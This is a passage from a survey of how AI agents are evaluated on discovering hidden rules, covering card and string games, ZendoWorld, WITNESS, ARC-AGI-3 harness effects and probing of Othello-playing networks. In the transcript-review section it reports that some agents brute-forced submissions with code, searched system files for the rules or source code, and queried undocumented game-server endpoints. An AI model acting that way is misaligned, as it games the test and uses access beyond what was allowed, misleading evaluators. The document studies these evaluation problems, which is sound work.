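Another way to check a stated rule is to run it and see what it accepts. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) does this with Eleusis, a card game in which players try to work out a secret rule for which cards can be played next. A language model turns the player's stated rule into code. The software then simulates 100 random continuations of the game, each up to 40 turns long, and checks at every turn whether the stated rule and the secret rule allow the same cards.

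This method ignores wording and can be fairer to the player. Suppose the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red. Only red cards can follow, so a player who says "only red cards" has drawn a valid conclusion. The simulation starts from the current position in the game, so it counts this answer as correct.

If the stated rule is wrong on 1% of cases, a test on 100 independent random cases will miss the error 37% of the time. The experimenter should therefore also run the stated rule on the diagnostic cases, which target the most likely errors.

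The easiest method is to ask a language model whether the two statements mean the same thing, but models make mistakes as judges. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had twelve models judge examples and guesses in a game about categories such as "animal" and "food", and compared a sample of their verdicts with a person's. Most were right 85 to 95% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.34 to 0.98.

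Even a small error rate in the judge matters if the agent can guess often. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong rules and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 45 wrong guesses has a 36% chance of getting credit for at least one. *Failing to Falsify* used a judge in games of up to 45 turns and counted a game as solved if any guess matched the rule, though it also checked the judge by hand. Where a judge is unavoidable, a person should check the verdicts that changed a result from failure to success.

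### Tests that could prove the agent wrong

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to form a narrower hypothesis, such as "even numbers increasing by two", and then propose examples that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. They heard "yes" each time and grew more confident in a wrong rule.

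*Failing to Falsify* reports that only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their current hypothesis for every one that fitted it. For the people whose first announcement was wrong, the average was 0.24.

A result supports a hypothesis only if the rival hypotheses made that result less likely. Testing 8, 10, 12 doesn't help to decide between "even numbers increasing by two" and "increasing numbers", because the answer should be "yes" under both rules, and a hundred more examples of the same kind would be no better. A single test of 1, 2, 3 is enough, because the answer should be "no" under the first rule and "yes" under the second.

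Whether an agent should try examples its hypothesis excludes depends on how the hypothesis differs from the hidden rule. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed this out in 1987, as Bertolazzi and colleagues explain. The table shows this for three-letter strings of a's and b's when the hidden rule is "more a's than b's".

| The agent's hypothesis | How it is wrong | A test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
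| Starts and ends with a | Too narrow | A string it excludes, such as aab (accepted) |
| Starts or ends with a | Too broad | A string it includes, such as abb (rejected) |
| Starts with a | Partly overlaps | Either kind, such as abb (rejected) or baa (accepted) |
| More b's than a's | No overlap | Any string |

The agent in Schema used both kinds of test. It refuted "ends in a" by testing ba, which fits that rule, and "starts and ends in a" by testing ac, which doesn't. An agent doesn't know in advance how its hypothesis is wrong, so it should use both kinds. How often an agent tests cases outside its hypothesis is a fair measure of how well it experiments only if its hypotheses are mostly too narrow, as they are when the first examples cover only a small part of what the hidden rule allows.

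Several benchmarks have given language models versions of Wason's task. *WILT* (2024) allows up to 30 tests of a hidden rule about three numbers, then a single guess. The rules are deterministic, so repeating a test reveals nothing new, but some models kept repeating tests. According to *Failing to Falsify*, the best model solved 26% of the problems.

*Failing to Falsify* tested eleven model configurations on 80 games each. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of its games, while Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off solved 6%. All eleven tried more examples that fit their current guess than examples that contradicted it. The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In one, they told the model to pick a property of its last example and try the opposite. In the other, they asked it to work out two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, where any example that didn't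 fit one rule fit the other.

With these prompts, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56% among the six configurations that reasoned before answering. The other five averaged 19% without help, 25% with the first prompt and 13% with the second. The gain among the reasoning models is better evidence that test choice matters than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the games the same. But test choice can't be the whole explanation, because switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though it tried a much smaller share of contradicting examples.

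The category game in *FALSIFYBENCH* is designed to make players' first hypotheses too narrow. For example, a player might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the 100 games, and GPT-5 Nano solved 12%. Models that used more of their tests on examples that fit their current hypothesis solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models.

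Because the players stated a hypothesis with every test, the researchers could see other mistakes that a record of wins and losses alone would not have revealed. Some players started looking for patterns in the spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GLM-5 did so at least once in 97.6% of the games it lost.

### ZendoWorld

ZendoWorld combines stating a rule, predicting cases and choosing experiments in one game. It has 28 hidden rules. Nine count simple features ("exactly two blue pieces"), nine compare quantities or depend on odd and even numbers, and nine combine conditions or depend on how pieces touch, point or stack. The 28th, "the same number of blue and red pieces", tests one agent that cannot express it.

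The agent starts with pictures of two scenes, one that fits the hidden rule and one that doesn't. On each turn, it designs a new scene and predicts whether it fits. If the prediction is right, the agent may guess the rule. After a wrong guess, the environment shows it a scene that fits either its rule or the hidden one, but not both. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or has collected 30 scenes.

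The researchers tested three ways of building an agent around a general-purpose model. The direct agent prompts the model for scenes and rules. The voting agent has the model propose many hypotheses, keeps 25 of them and weighs their predictions. The program-search agent has the model list the features in the scenes, then searches for a program that fits. A fourth agent, the oracle, uses an image recogniser built for these scenes instead of a general-purpose model, and it is given the language in which the rules are written. Each agent played every game five times, and the first three did so with each of four models.

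| Player | Rules found | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agent, GPT-5 mini | 35.7% | 52.5% |
| Direct agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 33.6% | 36.2% |
| Program search, GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| Program search, Qwen3.8-27B | 11.4% | 72.1% |
| Voting agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1% | 79.6% |
| Voting agent, Qwen3.8-27B | 15.7% | 80.7% |
| Oracle | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| People (six of the rules) | 73.3% | 53.9% |

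The best predictor, the voting agent with Qwen, found fewer than half as many rules as the direct agent with GPT-5 mini, whose predictions were little better than chance. Voting helps explain this, because several wrong hypotheses can together produce right answers. For example, if the hidden rule in the string game is "has at least two a's", the hypotheses "starts with a", "ends with a" and "has a in the middle" are each wrong on two of the eight three-letter strings, but a majority vote among them is right on all eight. An agent that voted this way would predict perfectly without having a correct rule to state.

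The prediction scores need careful interpretation because they come from scenes the agents designed while still learning. The most useful scene to try is one that half the remaining rules accept, and nobody can predict its label better than chance. The people's 53.9% may therefore partly reflect good experiments. A high score may reflect easy experiments, which the game encourages by allowing a guess at the rule only after a correct prediction. In a version with written descriptions instead of pictures, the voting agent exactly repeated an earlier scene in more than a quarter of its proposals. A fair measure of what an agent has learned would test it, after it has stopped learning, on new scenes chosen by the experimenter.

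The human sample is small. Nineteen people from the researchers' own institution played one to six games each, for a total of ten attempts at each of six rules. Individual results varied widely, but people solved at least half of their games even with the complex rules. The agents built on general-purpose models did much worse as the rules became more complex.

The agents failed partly because they had trouble seeing the scenes. When the researchers replaced the pictures with exact written descriptions, the share of rules found rose from 33.6% to 58.6% for the direct agent with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 10.7% to 56.4% for program search with Gemma 4. The voting agent improved with only one of the four models, so its main problem was probably finding the right hypothesis.

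The researchers also measured how informative each proposed scene was. They took up to 20 rules that fitted everything the agent had seen, weighted each by how probable it was under the game's rule language, and added up the weights of those that accepted the scene to get a probability p. The expected information, in bits, is then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A scene that splits the rules evenly gives 1 bit of information, a 90-to-10 split gives 0.47, and a scene on which all the rules agree gives none. In the version with written descriptions, the oracle's scenes averaged 0.542 bits and random scenes averaged 0.392. With GPT-5.6 Terra, program search averaged 0.245 bits and the other two agents stayed below 0.2, so by this measure all three would have learned more from random scenes.

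This measure can understate how informative a scene is to an agent, because it covers only 20 rules in the designers' own language. If a model is testing an unusual hypothesis, a scene that would show whether the hypothesis is true may score zero. The repeated scenes, however, are uninformative under any hypothesis.

Poor experiments may also hurt an agent's results less in this game than elsewhere. With written descriptions, the oracle found the rule in 135 of 140 games when it chose its scenes and in 134 when it used random ones. A player good at fitting rules to evidence can evidently manage with random evidence, especially since every wrong guess brings a counterexample. A rule-finding score from ZendoWorld therefore can't replace a separate measure of how well the agent experiments.

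### Deciding when to announce the rule

An agent can also have the right rule and not trust it, or announce a wrong one too soon. Louapre designed his version of Eleusis to measure this. In each of up to 30 turns, the player plays a card from its hand and learns whether the secret rule allows it. The player also states its best current rule, gives its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and decides whether to announce the rule officially. If it finds the rule, its score is

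(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong announcements

A player who has the right rule but waits a turn loses one point, and a player who announces a wrong rule loses two. If the player's rule is right with probability p, announcing it now is worthwhile when p is greater than 2(1 − p), or above two-thirds.

Twelve model configurations from seven laboratories each played 26 rules three times. All were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their current rule was often right only about 20% of the time. At that rate, announcing a rule loses 1.4 points on average. Most models partly compensated by announcing only when their confidence was 8 or more.

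Counting every turn probably makes the overconfidence look worse than it is. A player that is confident and right usually announces its rule and ends the game, so its rule is counted for only a turn or two, while a player that is confident but wrong can keep its rule for many turns, each counted as another error. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, but it also waited an average of 3.5 turns before announcing a correct rule, which gave it extra turns of being confident and right. Counting each new hypothesis once would avoid this problem.

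GPT-5.2 eventually solved 95% of its games, more than any other model, but it was slow to announce the rule, so it scored about 15, behind Claude Opus 4.5's 17.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 had the opposite problem and announced many wrong rules. The final score combines two skills, finding the rule and judging when to announce it. Louapre could separate them because he checked the players' current guesses at the rule on most turns without telling them the result.

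The stated rules also showed how some players went wrong. In one game, the hidden rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 included this in its statement but added that odd positions must be spades, that even positions must be diamonds, and that each rank could appear only twice. The suit conditions fitted the cards so far, but the hidden rule didn't require them. The game had already accepted a third nine, which contradicted the limit of two. Louapre has no human results, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

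### When the statement and the behaviour disagree

People in the grammar experiments judged new strings more accurately than chance without being able to state the rules. Psychologists call this implicit learning. An AI agent may also act correctly on a rule it can't state, and some agents have no way to state one. The CoinRun agent, for example, could only move and jump.

If an agent gets the diagnostic cases right but can't state the rule, the experimenter can conclude that it follows the rule on cases like those in the test, but has less reason to expect it to do so on other cases. The three voting rules show why. A majority vote among the first, middle and last letters is wrong on six of the 32 five-letter strings, including ababb, which it accepts although most of the letters are b's.

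Asking the agent an easier question may reveal more than asking it for the whole rule. The agent could choose between several written rules, or mark the part of a string that makes the string unacceptable, as participants did in one of the grammar experiments. If its marks are right in some places and wrong in others, it probably relies on several partial rules.

The opposite can happen too. In ICLWorld, GPT-6 Astra nearly always picked out the right rule but often failed the task. An agent may also know the rule but use it inefficiently. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 didn't have Schema's search tools. The agent began one level of a game with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 recorded steps, but it planned its route by hand and needed 233 actions. With the search tools, it needed 65.

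An agent that states the correct rule after passing an ignorance check has identified the rule, even if its later actions are poor. But an experimenter who wants to know how the agent will behave should give more weight to its actions than to its statement. For example, if an agent is supposed to leave every founding member of Star Alliance out of a count, its ability to name that category is of little use if it still counts United Airlines.

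An evaluator can check how closely an agent's stated rule matches its behavior by applying that rule to the test cases and comparing the results with the agent's own answers, whether or not either is correct. Suppose the hidden rule is "more a's than b's", and an agent states it correctly but accepts abb and rejects baa. If its other answers also fit "starts with a", it is probably using that rule, and its statement may be a good guess or something it worked out only when asked. Another agent might say "starts with a" and answer accordingly on every string. It has failed to learn the hidden rule, but its statement is a reliable guide to what it will do.

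Asking for a rule can also change what the agent does next. Three of these benchmarks ask for a hypothesis on every turn or with every test, which may make the agent experiment more systematically. Questioning a copy of the agent avoids this, as with the ignorance check. Comparing the original with another copy that had to state its hypothesis on every turn would measure the effect of asking.

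## Finding out why an agent succeeded or failed

An agent that fails the string game may never have worked out that the number of a's matters, or it may have misread the strings, or known the rule but miscounted. An agent that succeeds may have learned the rule or just tried strings until the environment accepted one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can change one part of the set-up at a time and read the record of what the agent did.

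| Possible explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the display | Show the same situation in a clearer format | The score rises |
| It didn't find the rule | Give it a rule card | The score rises |
| It couldn't act on the rule | Give it a rule card | The score stays low |
| It found the rule and then lost it | Keep its earlier reasoning or notes in view | The score rises |
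| It succeeded through search | Read the transcript | Successes follow many failed submissions |

### Giving the agent the rule

Ning and colleagues tested 18 models on 17 private games in WITNESS, the benchmark where agents draw paths across a grid under hidden rules. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the first five levels, 36.4 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (30.6) and GPT-6 Astra Pro (29.8). Fable 5 solved 24% of all the levels, but the other 76% includes levels it never saw, because a run ends at the first unsolved level and every later level counts as unsolved.

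The models' ranking also depends on how many levels are scored. The first few levels introduce the rule, while the later ones mostly make it harder to plan a path. Over all twenty levels, Astra Pro scored 12.8 and finished 10 of its 85 runs, while Fable 5 scored 8.3 and finished two runs.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from discovering the rules, Ning and colleagues wrote rule cards for the eight games in a separate validation set. Each card stated what counts as a solution, how the game works, and which direction each action moves in. Players normally have to discover the controls themselves, so a higher score with the card could come from knowing the controls rather than the rules. It could also come from having any extra guidance at all.

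The researchers controlled for this by running the same agents with a different text of the same length. This control text listed the same actions and gave general advice, such as deleting a rule as soon as an observation contradicts it, but it stated none of the game's rules. Comparing the agents' results with the card to their results with the control text gives a better estimate of how much the rules themselves helped. The table shows the average score on the first five levels and, in brackets, how many of 40 runs solved all five.

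| | No extra text | Control text | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 (30) | 63.6 (34) | 97.8 (40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 (25) | 68.8 (30) | 98.6 (40) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 (5) | 9.1 (6) | 10.1 (6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on other games | 15.9 (7) | 20.2 (8) | 47.7 (31) |

Opus 5 scored 34 points more with the card than with the control text, so it could act on the rules very well once it had them. But it also solved all five levels in 34 of 40 runs with the control text. Those runs would have brought its score to at least 85 if it had needed no more actions than the human players did. It scored 63.6, so it lost at least 21 points to extra actions, compared with only about 2 with the card. More than half of the 34-point gain therefore came from using fewer actions, not from solving more levels. On these games, Opus 5 mostly found the rules, or other rules that worked well enough,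 but it needed many moves to do so.

Qwen3.8-27B scored only one point higher with the rules than with the control text. It evidently couldn't use the rules, at least in this test, where the researchers turned off its extended reasoning and limited each reply to 8,192 tokens. Asking it which of several finished paths satisfied the card would have shown whether it misunderstood the rules or had trouble planning.

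The researchers also trained this model by reinforcement learning on 22 other games. Training raised its score by about 8 points without the card and by almost 38 points with it, so the model improved much more at using a rule than at finding one. The 47.7 figure may be too low, because in 57% of its replies with the card, the trained model used all its tokens reasoning about the rules and never wrote a plan. The harness then made a random move for it.

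Battleday and colleagues used the same control in DiG-bench, whose 70 text games each have their own laws. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person has won each game on a first attempt. The eight models that played all 70 games won between 1 and 50 of them, and Opus 5 won the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox for experiments.

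The description contained no strategies or moves, so the model still had to plan how to reach the goal. But it included the win condition, so the result doesn't distinguish between the difficulty of working out how a game behaves and that of working out the player's goal. Battleday and colleagues report no control text, but general advice is unlikely to explain 51 extra wins.

### Changing the display

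An agent that can't tell what is on the board will have trouble finding the rule. In WITNESS, the agent normally sees the board as text, with a legend that names each symbol. Ning and colleagues replaced both with the raw 64-by-64 grid of pixels and kept the rest of the harness the same. They also tried a minimal harness, which removed the text board, the agent's rule memory and other support all at once.

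| | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text board | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Raw grid | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal harness | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Opus 5 scored almost the same with the raw grid, so reading the display isn't its main difficulty with these games. Its much lower score with the minimal harness must come mainly from losing the memory and the other support. Opus 4.8 lost about half of its score on the raw grid, and Kimi K3 lost almost two-thirds. Kimi K3 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 with the text board and slightly behind with the grid. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so a ranking of these two models is weak evidence of which is better at finding rules.

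A text board makes the picture easier to read, and its legend also tells the agent which kinds of object exist. Deciding which features of a picture matter is part of finding the rule, so the models may have done worse with the raw grid partly because they no longer had this help.

The same problem affects a comparison that Battleday and colleagues made with ARC-AGI-3, which displays its games as coloured grids. They translated five of the games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people needed, though it had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's official games. This suggests that the grid display caused much of the difficulty, but the translators had to choose what to mention, and the harness was also different.

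*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's technical report, contains evidence to the contrary. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with the hand-built Duke harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the frames well enough but had lacked a strategy. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness. A result on one game doesn't show what limits the model on the others, so it is safest to repeat the display test on each environment.

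### Looking for search in the transcript

A high score needs checking as well, especially when the agent can run code. Ning and colleagues also tested four models with Prime Agent, a harness in which the model writes Python programs that can read the frames and submit moves. All four did much better, but a program can submit one path after another until the game accepts one. The researchers therefore reviewed the transcripts and rescored the same runs in two stricter ways.

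| | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent, all levels | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| Without mass submission or unattended play | 55.3 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 23.5 |
| Only moves produced without code | 4.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

The milder rescoring excludes a level if a single piece of code submitted at least three wrong paths. It also excludes levels that a script finished without the model looking at them, or while code was still running in the background. The stricter rescoring also excludes every level on which code produced the winning moves, even if the model had worked out the rule and written the program itself. Both allow code that only reads the picture. After an excluded level, all later levels in the run score zero, because the agent may have used what it gained there.

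Ning and colleagues warn against reading Opus 5's fall from 68 to 4 as proof that it had learned almost nothing. The figures describe how these runs went and don't estimate what the models would score without code. Later levels may build on earlier solutions that used code, and the agent may form its hypotheses partly by using a program to fit candidate rules to the evidence. The researchers' own results support this warning, since Opus 5 scored 30.6 in their standard harness, which doesn't allow code.

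The stricter count goes wrong because it treats two kinds of search alike. In the string game, one agent might submit all eight strings and keep the ones the environment accepts. Another might write "more a's than b's" as a program, use it to list the strings that satisfy the rule, and submit one of them. Both agents searched, but only the second could have succeeded on its first attempt.

The number of failed submissions before a success is therefore more informative than whether the agent used code. The milder rescoring comes closer to measuring this number, but it doesn't add up failures from separate pieces of code, so an agent that submits two wrong paths at a time can continue indefinitely without reaching the limit. A program that solves a new level at the first attempt still needs testing on diagnostic cases.

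Transcripts can also reveal attempts to get the answer without playing. If an attempt succeeded, the agent's high score would look like rule learning. Some agents in Prime Agent searched the system's files for the rules or the source code, and others sent requests to undocumented parts of the game server. None found anything useful, so the researchers didn't exclude any levels for this reason.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 100%

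The history of ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC Prize launched the benchmark on March 25 with *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), when the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Opus 5 30.2%.

On September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which sends the model a record of its earlier moves and visible replies but not its private reasoning. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

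The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, from an entry dated November 17, 2026, are 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The table doesn't include the harness, but according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, every model is tested with either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches Astra's adapter result, so GPT-6.2's score almost certainly comes from the adapter as well.

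Comparing scores from different harnesses can be very misleading. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

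But that article's title is an overstatement. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with similar settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old turns raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Those games are easier than the official ones, yet Sol still scored far below Astra's 99.9%. Astra needed the adapter to get its highest score, but the adapter does not fully explain that score, because Sol, an older model, had much the same help.

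### What the harness lets the agent forget

In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to find out which of the several differences between the two harnesses matter. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games and changed one part of the harness at a time. One part was a sentence in the Standard harness that invites the model to repeat in its reply anything it needs to remember.

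| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap between the Standard harness (first row) and the adapter (last row), without any of the model's private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the reasoning raised it by more than that.

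These are single runs, however, and Lencevicius acknowledges their uncertainty. Two runs of the same game with the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. In the third row, he replaced one game's run after raising the limit on summary length, and that game's score fell from 71.4 to 18.1. Using the earlier run instead would raise the row's average to 49.7 and reduce the share of the gap attributed to sending back the reasoning from 57% to 35%. He also chose games on which the adapter was already known to help. The results are good evidence that forgetting hurt this model, but they can't establish how much each remedy helps.

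He also ran a simpler experiment that shows when forgetting matters. GPT-6 Luna saw a fact early in a task and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 cases. When the harness kept only recent turns, Luna was right in all 200 cases if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 if it couldn't.

An agent that forgets a rule it worked out for itself can't look it up. It may be able to repeat the experiments that revealed the rule, but in ARC-AGI-3 this lowers its score. An agent that finds the rule quickly but keeps forgetting it can therefore look like one that learns slowly. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can ask a copy of the agent for the rule at several points in the run and check whether it answers correctly at one point but not at a later one.

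A richer harness helps less when the basic one already retains most of the run. On the two hardest tiers of DiG-bench, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in harnesses with tools than in the basic one, and Opus 5 gained nothing from Prime Agent, which had more than doubled Opus 5's score in WITNESS. DiG-bench's basic harness already keeps the model's reasoning where the provider allows it, and only 6.1% of runs were long enough to lose their earliest steps. DiG-bench's games are also less suited to the kind of path search that Prime Agent's programs carried out in WITNESS.

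### Whether memory and tools are part of the agent

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it planned to exclude harnesses from its official results. The technical report argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, since people solve these games without tools the first time they play them. A specialised harness can also contain much of the solution. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Even a harness with no built-in solutions may work only on games like those its designers had seen, in which case its score partly measures the designers' intelligence.

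OpenAI objected that the official harness was not neutral either. Its models are trained to build on their earlier private reasoning, which they keep in ChatGPT. In the Standard harness, the model had to make sense of the game again before every move, without access to the plans behind its earlier moves. Such a test measures a version of the agent that few people use. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the objection doesn't depend on that, because human players also remember their earlier thinking.

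ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted much of this in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings. ARC Prize responded sensibly to this problem by publishing both of Astra's scores, which lets readers compare models in the common harness and also see what each can do in its own.

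Memory needs less care than tools in these tests. Notes and retained reasoning contain only what the agent has seen or worked out, so they can't supply a rule it never found. But a program that can submit hundreds of attempts may let the agent succeed without learning the rule. The experimenter can allow code for planning and still limit the number of submissions. Anyone who later uses the model without that memory or those tools needs to test it again.

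## Evidence from inside the agent and from what it learns next

An experimenter who has an agent's weights can record its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. These can show whether the network keeps track of the quantity the hidden rule depends on. In the string game, that quantity is the lead, the number of a's minus the number of b's. An agent that has learned "starts with a" doesn't need to track the lead.

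The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict such a quantity from the activations. Much of what researchers know about how probes work and how their results can be misread comes from networks trained on the board game Othello.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

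In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network wasn't just repeating memorised games.

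To test whether the network's activations encoded the board, the researchers recorded the 512 activations at one layer partway through a game and paired them with the true state of each square (black, white or empty). They trained a probe on 80% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with an untrained network and with one trained on championship games. The table shows the share of squares the probes got right at the best layer.

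| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random legal games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways. A raw score means little on its own, because even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about the moves. The linear probe's 79.6% is only about six points above the score for an untrained network. For an agent that already had other abilities before practice, the equivalent control is the frozen agent.

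The nonlinear probe's 98.3% is far above its baseline, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe itself may have learned to compute the board from the moves. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, help check for this. In Othello, an experimenter could give each of the 60 possible moves an arbitrary label, "red" or "blue", and train the same kind of probe to predict the label of the latest move. The network's training doesn't involve these labels, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have learned them itself. A probe is more trustworthy if it does much better on the real quantity than on the arbitrary one.

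Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by training linear probes to label discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out sixty moves' worth of captures, so the network must have done most of that computation. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

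The choice of baseline matters too. In Nanda and colleagues' study, an untrained network gave only 34 to 37% accuracy, worse than calling every square empty. A stronger baseline, guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, gave 61.8%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests measuring a probe against a floor, which is what simple information already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

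share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg mostly applies this to R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction explains, but it also works for accuracy. Here the floor is 61.8%, and the ceiling is 100% because the moves fully determine the board. The "black or white" linear probe recovers about 35% of the range between them, and the "mine or yours" probe recovers 99%.

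The ceiling can also change with the data, so a drop in a probe's R² doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the quantity less well. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several noisy studies, then changed the data. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of it that the probe recovered hardly changed (78% and 82%). Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models, including the Othello one, and found that the input text alone largely explains some of their results.

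### Changing the activation

A network may contain a quantity without using it. For example, a network in the string game might compute the lead as a by-product but base its answer on the first letter, and a probe would still read the lead perfectly. To find out whether the lead matters, the experimenter has to change it inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

Li and colleagues did this by adjusting the activations until their probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish its prediction and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the network can't have memorised which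 moves to predict for them.

Nanda and colleagues needed only a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction their probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. This gave 0.10 errors for changing a disc's colour and 0.02 for erasing a disc.

In the newest Othello study, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used linear probes to tell legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn. They also found that the activations alone gave some warning of an illegal move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, their detector ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, or about 75% after further processing of the activations. But they didn't change the activations, so their results don't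 show whether the network uses any of this information to choose a move.

A successful edit can also mislead. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in a row because later layers partly restored the original board. A large enough edit may produce the expected answer through a computation the network doesn't normally use, so an equally large edit in a random direction is a useful control.

A successful edit also doesn't rule out other ways for the network to reach its answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Yet editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors. They suspect that the network has several circuits and uses simpler ones when few squares are empty.

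Experimenters also can't replace the edit with a comparison of probes. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one version of Othello's rules. For one pair of versions, the probes' board directions were only moderately similar, yet editing with directions from the classic game changed the network's behaviour on the other game about as well as editing with the other game's own directions.

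### A board or many local rules

These experiments are good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but they don't show that it has learned a general rule for trapping discs. Researchers who traced its individual neurons in 2024 concluded that it works out the board from many small, independent rules. One neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct it. The neuron's rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

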